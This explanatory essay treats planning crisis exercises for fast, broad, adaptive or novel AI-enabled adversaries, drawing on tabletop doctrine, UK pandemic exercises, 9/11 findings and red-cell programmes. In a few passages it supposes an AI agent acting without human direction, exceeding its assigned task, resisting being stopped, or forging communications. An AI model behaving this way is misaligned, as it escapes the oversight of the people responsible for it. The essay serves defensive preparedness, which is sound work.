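# Representing machine-speed, adaptive and novel AI threats in exercise scenarios

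## How a crisis exercise is built, and what a fast, adaptive or novel adversary changes

In a crisis exercise, the people who would handle a real emergency, such as hospital managers, network engineers or government ministers, respond to an invented one while organisers watch and take notes. Governments, armed forces and companies hold these exercises for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. When the scenario includes an adversary, most exercises assume that it moves about as fast as the people opposing it, follows a sequence of events that the organisers fixed in advance, and resembles known attackers. An adversary that is an AI system, or uses one, may break any of these assumptions, and a different part of the exercise depends on each.

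### Forms and parts

Exercise planners distinguish between exercises in which participants discuss a response and those in which they carry it out. The US doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), classes seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games as discussion-based, and drills and larger exercises with a real-time response as operations-based. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, instead counts games, in which players may compete on a simulated network, as operational.

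A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which players say how they would respond to a described crisis, without touching real systems. In a live-fire exercise, defenders protect working computer systems against real attacks on a cyber range, which is a closed network of simulated organisations. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the events that combine the two, Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has organised since 2010. Some teams work on an emulated network while others practise decisions and communication.

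The players respond to the crisis, usually in the jobs they hold in real life. The control cell releases information to them, decides outcomes and can stop the exercise. In a small tabletop exercise, the control cell may be a single facilitator. It also speaks for people and organisations that are absent, such as the police or a supplier, though larger exercises give this task to a separate simulation cell. A red cell is a small group that thinks as the adversary, either to devise the threat beforehand or to play it during the exercise. In a live-fire exercise, the attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team. Evaluators record what the players do without taking part.

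Players receive information through injects, such as an email, an alert, a news report or a phone call. The control cell works from a timed list of injects called the master scenario events list. Under HSEEP, each entry includes a scenario time, a sender, a recipient, a message and the response the planners expect. Play is divided into turns, in which the players receive information and make decisions before the scenario moves on. Game time is the time that passes inside the scenario, rather than the hours the players spend in the room. Adjudication means deciding what results from a move.

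### A scripted ransomware tabletop

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA, publishes ready-made tabletop packages on this and many other emergencies, and CISA supplies template objectives, scenarios and discussion questions with each. The ransomware manual from CISA (2023) even has a blank on its title page for the name of the organisation. An invented hospital might fill such a template with a list like this one:

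| Game time | Type of entry | What happens | Recipient | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 07:40 | Inject | Ward staff cannot open patient files | Head of IT | Disconnect the file server, call the incident team |
| Monday 08:30 | Contingency inject | A second ward loses its files | Head of IT | Disconnect the file server |
| Monday 13:00 | Inject | A note demands payment within 72 hours | All players | Settle who may decide on payment, ring the police |
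| Wednesday 09:00 | Inject | A journalist asks whether patients are in danger | Press officer | Agree on one statement |

Five managers start the exercise at nine in the morning. The facilitator reads out the first inject and they discuss it for twenty minutes, which makes one turn. The head of IT says that she would disconnect the file server. The facilitator then adjudicates, which means deciding what follows from her action. No more files are locked, but the hospital pharmacy, which relied on the same server, has to switch to paper. Since the players have done what the planners expected, the facilitator skips the 08:30 entry and moves the game clock to one o'clock. A colleague plays the police and later the journalist. By noon the scenario has covered three days, and the evaluator has compared the players' answers with the last column of the table.

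Nobody at that table played the attackers. Whoever wrote the list had already decided all the attackers' moves, so nothing the players did on Monday could have changed the journalist's call on Wednesday. This design is common, at least in published research. Vykopal and colleagues (2024) screened 140 academic papers and reviewed 14 closely. Eight of those described an exercise's format in enough detail to classify it. In seven, facilitators presented the players with a series of injects, and the eighth added cards and a diagramming task to the same pattern. The sample is small and leaves out any exercises that armed forces and companies do not publish.

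### Speed

For an exercise designer, an adversary is fast when its adversary cycle is shorter than the players' decision cycle. The adversary cycle is the time the adversary takes to observe, choose and act once. The decision cycle is the time the players' organisation takes to learn of an event, decide and act. If the adversary cycle lasts *a* and the decision cycle *d*, the adversary completes about *d*/*a* cycles before the players' first response takes effect. Suppose the hospital needs two hours to notice the locked files, find somebody with authority and disconnect the server. In that time, a criminal who reconsiders his next step twice a day will make at most one move, while a program that needs five minutes per cycle will make twenty-four. The same attacker can therefore be fast against a ministry and slow against an automatic filter.

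A machine-speed attack does not fit the usual turn-based format. In the hospital exercise, the attack stops whenever the managers start to talk and resumes when the facilitator moves the clock. This does no harm when the attacker is a human gang, which would not have done much in those twenty minutes anyway. Turns also usually compress time. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues noted in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) that, with well-chosen injects, a group can work through weeks of an incident in a few hours. A machine-speed attack may instead require an hour of discussion about a single minute, and the designer then has to choose what the attack does during that hour.

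Sending injects faster is mostly the wrong way to represent a fast adversary. Zacharis and colleagues warn planners that too many injects, or injects in too quick succession, can paralyse the response, though tabletops often overload players on purpose to imitate the stress of an emergency. Overload gives players too much to read, which is a different problem from speed. A player facing a fast adversary may have one clear report and make a sensible decision based on it, then find that the situation it described ended an hour ago.

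### Breadth

Breadth means the adversary strikes many targets at once. Planners know this property best of the four. In ENISA's *Cyber Europe* exercise of June 2026, rail and shipping incidents unfolded simultaneously across EU member states.

An attack that hits many organisations at once is too broad for both the scope and the control cell of an ordinary tabletop exercise. Zacharis and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on two or three critical processes or systems, which is right for most purposes because an exercise that tries to test everything tests nothing well. But this leaves the rest of the country intact. In a hospital exercise, managers can ring the police, the software supplier and the hospital in the next town, and a member of the control cell will always answer. If the same attack has hit two hundred hospitals, the supplier has no engineer to send and the neighbouring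 hospital has no spare beds. To represent this, the control cell has to know the state of many organisations that nobody is playing and keep its answers about them consistent.

Control cells quickly run short of staff. In some of the university exercises that Vykopal and colleagues (2026) ran, several student teams needed an instructor's judgement at the same time, and some waited while others went ahead. This happened even though the scenarios had been rehearsed and reply templates had been prepared.

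### Adaptation

An adaptive adversary chooses its moves based on what the players do. If the head of IT disconnects the file server, the adversary looks for another way in or attacks the backups she now relies on. The master scenario events list cannot represent such an adversary, because its author has to write the adversary's moves before knowing what the players will do.

Ordinary exercises respond to players mostly to bring them back to the planned course. The 08:30 entry in the hospital's list is what HSEEP planners call a contingency inject. The control cell holds it in reserve and uses it when a player has not taken an expected action, to give the exercise another chance of meeting its objectives. The adversary seems to change its behaviour, but the change is designed to serve those objectives. An adaptive adversary changes course for its own advantage, and may well lead the players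 away from what the planners hoped to see.

Branching scripts can partly adapt an exercise to what a team does. On the software platform that Vykopal and colleagues (2026) describe, different choices by a team can trigger different injects. But designers still have to think of every branch in advance, which Vykopal and colleagues report they find hard. Exercises that read well on paper stalled when trainees missed an action that the designer had thought obvious and that the next step depended on.

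Adjudication also matters more when the adversary adapts. In the scripted tabletop, the ransom note would have arrived at one o'clock however the facilitator ruled on the file server. An adaptive adversary chooses its next move based on the ruling, so a careless ruling in the first turn distorts every later turn.

### Novelty

A threat is novel when its behaviour lies outside the experience of the players and the planners. If only the players lack that experience, the planners can still describe the threat, predict a sensible response and judge the players against it. If the planners lack it too, they have no tested response to enter in the last column of the list, and the adjudicator has no precedent for what a given defence would achieve. Evaluation is also harder, because evaluators in many exercises compare the players' conduct with established plans, and no plan may exist.

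Novelty causes a problem earlier, when planners choose the scenario. Zacharis and colleagues recommend that planners look at the most prevalent threats to their sector and then pick a plausible attacker to match, such as a criminal group, a hacktivist or a group with ties to a state. This is sound advice for an organisation that has never rehearsed ransomware, but following it strictly rules out any threat without a track record.

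Long lead times make matters worse. As a rule of thumb, the same methodology estimates preparation time by multiplying the length of the exercise in days by scores from one to five for complexity and for the number of stakeholder groups, dividing the result by a similar score for the planners' experience, and adding six months. A two-day national exercise of the highest complexity, with many outside partners and planners of middling experience, would take 6 + (2 × 5 × 5)/3, or about 23 months, to prepare. Planners can revise the threat during that time, and would have to if it involved AI systems.

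### Four properties, separately and together

None of the four properties implies another. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread worldwide before any committee could meet, but it uses a single technique, and one fix stops it wherever administrators apply it. The worm is fast and broad, but it does not adapt, and after the first outbreak it is no longer novel. An intruder who rewrites his fraudulent emails each time the IT department blocks them does adapt, but at a human pace and by well-known methods. A novel attack can be slower still. For example, an attacker might spend a year altering a water company's maintenance records, a line at a time, until the company's own engineers shut down the wrong pumps.

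The label "AI-enabled attack" in a scenario note gives the control cell very little information. The designer has to state which properties the adversary has, and in which combinations, because some properties reinforce each other. A fast adversary that also adapts can get round a defence before the defenders have confirmed that the defence worked. A broad adversary that adapts can learn from its failure at one target and arrive better prepared at the next.

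The designer must also decide who directs the adversary. In some scenarios, human attackers use an AI system to write their emails or search for weaknesses. However fast the system works, the attackers are still people who want something, and the players can bargain with them, threaten them, trace their money or arrest them. In others, an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, acts without human direction. If people also cannot readily stop it, the situation is one of loss of control. Half of the hospital's list then makes no sense, because there may be no ransom note and nobody who would care about a payment. The most useful person to call may be an engineer at the company that built or runs the system, so the designer has to decide whether that company is a player, is voiced by the control cell or cannot be reached. In mixed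 cases, people give an agent a task and it goes on to do things they never asked for.

The kind of adversary does not determine the four properties. Human criminals with a good AI tool, for example, may act faster and more broadly than an undirected agent that moves slowly to avoid notice.

### What the exercise is for

Exercises serve different purposes, and the purpose decides how much speed, breadth, adaptation or novelty an exercise can bear.

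In exercises that train people, players learning a procedure need an adversary they can follow and sometimes beat, and they need to see the effects of their actions. If an attack ends before they have found the right procedure in the manual, they may learn that the procedure is too slow, but they will not have practised it.

Other exercises test a plan. The Cyber Europe 2026 scenario included the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private incident-response services, and according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* account, players were expected to follow a set procedure for calling on it. A fixed script helps this kind of test, because two teams that face the same events can be compared and a failure points to the procedure. If the adversary chooses its own moves, each team faces different events and their results are harder to compare. Targets also need checking. One sample objective in the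 methodology of Zacharis and colleagues is to detect and contain a phishing campaign, a wave of fraudulent emails, within two hours. A team could fully meet that target against an attacker who had finished in ten minutes.

Exploratory exercises are for problems that nobody has solved. Vykopal and colleagues (2024) reviewed work arguing that ordinary tabletops misrepresent uncertain, tangled problems because the designer makes them manageable during planning, and that players should instead bring their own unsolved problems and make them manageable during the exercise. Novel threats fit most naturally in exploratory exercises, which are run because there is no right answer.

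Large exercises tend to have several aims. ENISA's *CE26 Player Guide*, written for the players of Cyber Europe 2026, lists testing and improving readiness, building trust between organisations and offering training. Planners who add a machine-speed adversary to such an event need to rank its aims first, because an attack that overwhelms every team in the opening ten minutes could answer an exploratory question but spoil two days of training.

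## Recognising when an exercise rehearses only familiar threats

An organisation can rehearse much the same emergency every year without anyone deciding to. Planners think first of recent events, sponsors ask for something plausible, and existing plans determine what there is to test.

### Why planners return to the same threats

British pandemic exercises show a habit of rehearsing the latest outbreak, though each choice was sensible on its own. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the UK's handling of Covid-19, describes the exercises that governments in the UK held from 2003 onwards. Officials rehearsed SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, in June 2003, after the first British case. They rehearsed a surge of Ebola patients in March 2015, during the West African epidemic, and MERS, another coronavirus disease, in February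 2016, the year after an outbreak in South Korea.

Sponsors reasonably want plausible scenarios, because players who don't believe a scenario will argue with it instead of responding. British risk assessors described each type of risk through one "reasonable worst case", which had to be challenging yet plausible and to pass a threshold of likelihood. But nobody can estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented threat with much confidence, so people easily come to treat "plausible" as meaning "like something that has already happened".

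Existing plans further narrow the choice of scenario. An exercise that tests a plan can only cover a threat that already has one, and the only UK-wide pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, was for influenza. At best, officials fix the faults the exercise finds and the next exercise tests the revised plan, so threats without a plan are left out each time. Using language models to draft scenarios may also make them more alike.

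### Influenza, Exercise Cygnus and Exercise Alice

Before Covid-19, the UK's risk assessments contained two worst cases for human infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, assessors estimated 820,000 deaths from an influenza pandemic and 200 from an emerging disease other than influenza. They based the smaller figure on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, and assumed that basic contact tracing would control the disease. Nobody assessed the risk of a new disease spreading as widely as influenza. Some witnesses told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Covid-19 had been too unlikely to foresee, but its chair, Baroness Hallett, rejected this because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

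Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, was a major rehearsal of a familiar threat, pandemic influenza. More than 950 people from central and devolved government, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part over three days, and the exercise was built around four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee. The scenario opened in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Cygnus worked well as a test of a health system under strain. It produced 22 detailed lessons and found that the UK's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. But because it started in week seven, players had no opportunity to try to stop the disease from spreading at the outset.

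Exercise Alice, held eight months earlier, did concern a coronavirus. In its scenario, three patients arrived in hospital with MERS, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Players discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people in 2015, whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether hotels could house those isolated. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a diagnostic test with a plan to scale it up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

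The health department, which had commissioned Alice, never assigned the actions to anyone. It carried out some of them in part, but nobody wrote the paper on South Korea or planned for quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to help, first heard of Alice in autumn 2022. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might slow a new disease that spread on the scale of influenza.

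Alice therefore suggests that using stranger scenarios is not enough. Planners had chosen the less familiar threat and players had raised several of the right questions, but the UK still entered 2020 without a system for mass testing or quarantine. Of the 22 lessons from Cygnus, which rehearsed a more familiar threat, 14 were still incomplete in June 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Acting on Alice might not have contained Covid-19, since the exercise imagined dozens of cases, not millions. But by not acting on it, the UK lost the chance to work out its policy on isolation before it needed one.

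Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its planning. She also recommended that governments publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported.

### What the 9/11 Commission meant by imagination

The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its final report, gives several examples of officials who had considered that airliners could be used as weapons, although the failure of imagination is often taken to mean that nobody had.

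In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways al Qaeda might seize an aircraft. They judged it unlikely because they assumed the hijackers would want to negotiate the release of prisoners, which a suicide operation would not allow. Someone at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards US and Canadian airspace, proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. Planners dropped the idea early as too unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. NORAD did rehearse for aircraft used as weapons, but its planners assumed these would come from abroad, leaving time to identify the target and send up fighters.

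A discussion exercise chaired in 1998 by Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, came closer. In its scenario, terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters from a nearby base, but would need rules of engagement from the President and had no way to get those rules in time. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

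The failure was therefore more institutional than individual, and the commissioners concluded that governments should find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" imagination. They also warned about hindsight. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculation among tens of thousands of reported threats, perhaps hundreds of thousands. No exercise programme could cover that many threats. But a planner could review in an afternoon the few assumptions that led planners to set aside the plots in these examples: that hijackers want to bargain, and that there will be time to intercept them.

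### Luchins's water jars

Practising one method can hide simpler alternatives, as experiments published by Abraham Luchins in 1942 illustrate on a small scale. Subjects had to measure out a quantity of water using three unmarked jars. If jar A holds 18 units, B holds 75 and C holds 4, they can obtain 49 units by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice (75 − 18 − 4 − 4). Subjects solved several problems that needed this method, B − A − 2C. Luchins then gave them problems such as jars of 25, 54 and 4 with a target of 21, where the practised method still works but so does A − C. Most people who had not practised found the short method, while many who had practised kept using the long one.

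Luchins called this *Einstellung*, or mental set, and believed that practice problems after the first made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by randomly assigning 81 students to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Every student then attempted two problems that either method would solve, one that only the short method would solve, and two more that either method would solve.

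| Share of students who | No practice | 1 problem | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems | 40 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that needed the short method | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

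Each group had only about 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline is large and statistically clear. More than half of the students who did 40 practice problems failed a one-step sum that nearly all the unpractised students solved. Yet performance had seemed good during practice. Accuracy stayed at 95% or above, and students in the 40-problem group took about 18 seconds on their last practice problem, compared with 32 seconds for those who had only one.

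A team that rehearses ransomware every year will probably get faster and make fewer mistakes, and the exercise evaluator's reports will show steady improvement. The evaluator should worry that the team has also become worse at noticing when its method no longer fits, because the reports would not show this.

The percentages do not apply to organisations. A student alone with an arithmetic puzzle forms a habit in minutes, whereas a ministry exercises once a year, loses staff in between and contains people who disagree. Disagreement may break a mental set, although Hallett found that groupthink had often weakened the advice British ministers received. The setting also matters. In the two experiments of *Einstellung defused*, people who handled real jars at a sink persisted with the long method significantly less than people who worked on paper. Neither experiment involved managing a crisis,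 so they do not establish that live exercises lead to less rigid habits than tabletops.

In the jar experiment, none of the students given ten practice problems used the short method on both of the first two problems, but 60% used it on both of the last two, after a single problem that the long method could not solve. An occasional scenario in which the usual response fails may have a similar effect on a crisis team and is worth trying. Telling people to stay alert takes little effort and may also help. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that more than half of Luchins's practised subjects found the short solution when he told them "Don't be blind", though many still missed it.

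### The reply from all-hazards planning

Emergency planners respond that nobody can prepare separately for every threat, so an organisation should build general capacities, such as a duty roster, clear authority, spare staff and working communications, and adapt them to each emergency. On this view, a familiar scenario does no harm, because a hospital that rehearses a flood is also practising for a cyberattack. The senior British officials who gave evidence to the inquiry mostly took some version of this position. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, said that it had lacked the staff for multiple pandemic scenarios. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser when Covid-19 arrived, said that ready-made responses to every eventuality were impossible but that generic capabilities mattered everywhere.

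The pandemic offers some evidence that general capacity built for one purpose can serve another. Preparations for leaving the European Union had nothing to do with disease, but the minister Oliver Dowden told the inquiry that they had made the government "match fit", because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. He was defending his own record, and the same preparations had taken people away from pandemic work, but the extra administrators did carry over to the pandemic response.

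Other capacities could not carry over because they did not exist. Officials had described the influenza strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but it treated wide spread of the disease as inevitable. It therefore created no demand for mass testing, mass contact tracing or quarantine, and no exercise in any of the four UK nations rehearsed them. When Covid-19 came, governments virtually abandoned the strategy and built test-and-trace systems from scratch. Clarke's exercise had instead shown that a general capacity, the fighters, was available but that nobody had a quick way to authorise its use against a civilian aircraft.

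So the all-hazards reply holds for capacities that familiar threats also require, but fails where the new threat requires something that no familiar scenario did, or requires it much sooner. Tested backups and a current list of phone numbers should be as useful against an AI adversary as against a criminal gang. Authority to disconnect a system may be less useful against the AI adversary if staff must hold a meeting before using it, because they may need to act sooner than that.

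### An early AI tabletop

In June 2024 CISA held what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, led the four-hour exercise for more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft building in Virginia. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI, IBM and Cisco, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed (CyberScoop, 2024).

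The new element in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* was the AI system at the centre of the incident. The objectives concern cyber incidents "involving an AI-enabled system" and companies' procedures for a "multistage AI incident", but none of the four specifies who attacks or at what pace. A scenario in which a human intruder spent three weeks tampering with a company's chatbot could have met them all. Three of the four concern information sharing between government and industry, which is useful only if the partners are reachable, have time to talk and can trust the channel.

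This was a reasonable place to start in 2024, because the partners had no agreed way of working together on such incidents. Unlike the British health department after Alice, CISA set out to put the lessons into a playbook for AI incidents, and it used a second tabletop to test a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. But the subject of the second exercise came from the plan the first had produced, and a playbook for collaboration naturally leads to more exercises about collaboration. Planners who reuse the published scenarios should check what the attacker does and how quickly, rather than rely on the words "artificial intelligence" in the title.

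### Listing the shared assumptions

A planner can look for such gaps by comparing past exercises and identifying the assumptions they all share. The table lists seven to start with. The last two follow from speed and adaptation, and the hijacking cases depended on two of the seven, a readable motive and time to decide.

| Assumption | How it appears in past exercises | How an AI adversary could break it |
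|---|---|---|
| The attacker is human | Players bargain, threaten or call the police | No person directs the AI agent, or the person who started it cannot stop it |
| The motive is readable | Players predict the next target from what the attacker wants | The agent pursues a goal that the players do not know or would not recognise |
| One incident happens at a time | A single team handles everything | The agent acts at many sites at once |
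| Outside help is available | The supplier and the neighbouring hospital always answer | The same attack has hit them too |
| Communications are trustworthy | Players accept every call and email as genuine | The adversary forges a manager's voice or reads the response team's messages |
| There is time to decide | The attack pauses while players talk | The adversary completes many cycles during one discussion |
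| A fix stays fixed | The control cell rules the attack contained and moves on | The adversary looks for another way in |

The review then takes five steps:

1. Collect the scenario, list of injects and final report of every exercise from the past five years or so. Work from these papers, because people's memories favour the exercises that went well.
2. For each exercise, write down whether each assumption held.
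3. Mark the assumptions that held every time and that an AI adversary could break.
4. For each marked assumption, find the parts of the current plan that depend on it. If the plan says "ask the supplier to restore the system", it depends on outside help.
5. Choose one or two to break in the next exercise, and name the person who will act on the result, with a date.

The hospital's ransomware exercise would score seven out of seven. The gang wanted money, attacked only one hospital, and waited while the managers talked. The police answered the phone, the journalist was genuine, and disconnecting the file server stopped the damage permanently. It can still be a good exercise, but if the previous four had the same conditions, the hospital knows very little about how it would cope without them.

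Breaking all seven assumptions at once would be a mistake in most exercises, because the evaluator could not tell which one had made the players fail. If only outside help is missing, the managers have to find out what they can restore on their own, and a failure points to something they can fix.

In this review, people can list only the assumptions they notice. The belief that did most harm in British pandemic planning, that a pandemic would spread whatever the government did, is not in the table, and officials who had worked with the influenza strategy for years might not have thought to write it down. South Korean officials, who had contained MERS in 2015, would probably have questioned it at once. It therefore helps to show the list to someone from another country or industry before choosing which assumptions to break. It also helps to add threats devised by red cells or drawn from fiction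 and futures research, because these need not start from the organisation's own past.

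## Devising unprecedented threats with red cells, fiction and futures methods

A planner who wants a threat the organisation has never faced can ask other people to invent one, or can build one systematically from parts. Governments have tried both, using intelligence analysts, novelists, engineers and illustrators. The result may be a memo, a short film or a table of possibilities, but it is seldom an exercise, so someone still has to turn it into injects that players can act on.

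### The CIA Red Cell and the novelists at Homeland Security

CIA director George Tenet created a Red Cell the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes it as a small group, mainly of CIA analysts, that worked first on terrorism and later on most regions and subjects. According to an account excerpted on the blog Isegoria, Tenet told the cell's founders to bring him things that others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable.

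The few Red Cell memos that have become public are short, and each works out the consequences of a single supposition. In a February 2010 memo, which WikiLeaks published that summer, the analysts supposed that foreign governments had come to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, and worked out how those governments might then stop cooperating over the detention of suspects. A planner can easily turn a memo like this into a discussion exercise by using the supposition as the opening situation and releasing the consequences one at a time as injects.

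Nearly all the other memos are secret, so outsiders cannot count how many anticipated later events. An organisation with its own red cell can check its own memos by having members date their claims and rereading them a few years later.

A red cell also depends on someone senior who wants to be contradicted. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, an earlier CIA director, William Colby, proposed a formal devil's advocate for American intelligence. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts that the proposal led to no new body or procedure, although its lessons later encouraged the creation of the Red Cell.

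The US Department of Homeland Security brought in outsiders to imagine terrorist attacks. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog post relaying a June 2004 Washington Post article, describes the department's Analytic Red Cell office. The office typically gathered about 20 people for a day in rented offices near Washington and split them into smaller groups, each with a different question about how terrorists might attack. The guests included philosophers, programmers, a pop musician and a thriller writer. The novelist Brad Meltzer joined a chemist and a psychologist, according to The New Republic's *Novel Approach*. Meltzer explains in *Heroes For A Day* that the department already had hundreds of people who had read the same books and had the same thoughts about the same targets. The mix in his group made sense because a novelist can supply a motive and a sequence of events,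 and a chemist can say whether the plot would work.

Exercises can use invented plots directly if a second group has to discover them. *Red gaming in support of the war on terrorism* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2004) describes a July 2003 exercise in Albuquerque in which two groups played terrorist cells planning attacks on the Washington subway, one with radioactive material and the other with a biological agent. Two more groups played the intelligence services and tried to work out the cells' plans. This format suits novel threats because the organisers do not have to specify a correct response beforehand. The intelligence players see only traces of the plots, and the organisers can observe which traces they misread.

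Exercise planners can group novelists' plots by what defenders would have to cope with. If sixty of 100 plots would leave a hospital unable to trust its own email, one exercise on working without email covers all sixty. This answers the objection that such plots are too specific to plan against, though the objection holds for prevention. A reader commenting on a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) calculated that if each of 100 plots cost a million dollars to prevent, the government would spend $100 million and could still miss the next attack.

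### Red Team Défense

The French armed forces ministry gave writers a much larger role in Red Team Défense, a programme launched in 2019. It brought together science-fiction authors, scriptwriters and illustrators without military experience to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. In *La Red Team Défense*, Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022) explain that the ministry looked so far ahead because a nuclear-missile submarine takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty. One conceived in 2022 will therefore have to face the conflicts of the 2070s. All three authors worked on the programme or for the institutions running it.

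The writers acted as a red cell, with support from four other groups. *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (Fayet and Férey, 2023) lists a Blue Team of ministry staff, a Purple Team of academics, a White Team of scientific advisers and a Black Team that coordinated the project. The paper puts the budget at more than €2 million.

The writers began with one or more hypotheses previously considered unthinkable. Researchers briefed them on the science and politics, and the ministry introduced them to military life. The writers then worked out the consequences of each hypothesis in an extreme scenario, and designers made videos, illustrations and 3D models of its main moments. Roussié and colleagues insist that even an extreme scenario must remain plausible, because military readers will otherwise argue with it.

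In one of the first scenarios, *P-Nation*, ecological disasters in the 2030s drive millions of people from their homes. Some end up at sea, joined by people who have refused a compulsory identity chip. Their floating shanty towns grow into a nation without territory, which raids the land for supplies and attacks industrial sites. The adversary is new because it has no capital to threaten or border to close. A planner who borrowed the scenario would still need to pick a single day, a place and a set of players, because the published story covers years.

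The ministry used the scenarios mostly for discussion. Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2024* counts eight of them and says they served as a basis for exchanges between officials who work on the future of defence. ITPro's *French army will employ sci-fi writers to predict cyber threats* reported that the original plan included role-playing games in which the writers would play hostile states and terrorists. Games followed later, and Theatrum Belli's *Ouverture*, a summary of the sponsoring agency's work in 2025, mentions a wargame named after the Red Team. In RADAR, the successor programme launched in November 2024, soldiers, industrialists and civilians work out how a scenario in which a bacterium is destroying the world's plastic would affect French industry and public health.

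Scenario writers may repeat ideas from books and films, as the French team often did. Michaud (2025), in *Le programme Red Team de l'armée française*, found that most of the technologies in the team's public scenarios had already appeared in fiction. The team's space elevator appears in a 1979 Arthur C. Clarke novel, and its energy-saving combat suits resemble the desert suits in *Dune*. A plot familiar to cinema-goers may still be one that a ministry has never rehearsed, but borrowing plots narrows the range of scenarios. Michaud's table of imagined technologies includes neural implants, gene printers and mosquito-sized drones, but no AI system that acts as an adversary in its own right.

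A commissioned scenario can also flatter its sponsor. In *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*, people have withdrawn into virtual communities, each with its own version of reality, and civilian institutions are powerless. The army breaks up these "safe spheres" and holds the country together. Sangar (2025) argues in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* that such stories present the armed forces as the only institution able to cope, and so make a larger political role for them easier to accept. Planners can check any commissioned scenario for the same pattern. If the sponsor always resolves the crisis in the story, the exercise will not reveal the sponsor's weaknesses.

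Most of the scenarios are secret, and Michaud notes that members of the team wrote most of the research on the programme. The study by Fayet and Férey, which draws on interviews, is the nearest thing to an independent evaluation. Officials who worked on foresight told them that the writers had made the hierarchy more open to neglected subjects such as the environment. But the scenarios had not spread through the whole ministry. Some officials thought they were set too far ahead, in 2030 to 2060, and did not explain how the world would get there. The published versions also did not name a real adversary, which made the conclusions harder to apply.

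### Fictional intelligence and the effect of detail

August Cole and P. W. Singer, two American writers on defence, stay closer to the present. They use the term fictional intelligence for stories in which the characters are invented but the technology and politics come from research. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a war between the United States and China, has hundreds of endnotes, and its weapons already existed or were in development. A writer using this method interviews specialists, chooses a character who would see the threat at close range, tells the story from that character's point of view and documents the facts it relies on.

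A planner can stop such a story where the character has to make a decision and let the players make it instead. When a player objects that no machine could do what the story describes, the control cell can use the notes to point to one that has, so the exercise can continue.

Detail makes stories like these convincing but less likely to come true, because two events together can never be more probable than either alone. People often judge otherwise, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their subjects included 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability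 of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which is the kind of detail a good storyteller adds.

A scenario's probability falls quickly as details are added. If it contains five independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The details are harmless in the exercise itself, where players need names, times and places, but they do harm if officials then use the story to rank threats or divide a budget. Anyone who has to estimate likelihood should therefore see the bare event, such as "an attack disables several hospitals' records at once", before reading any story about it.

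### Threatcasting

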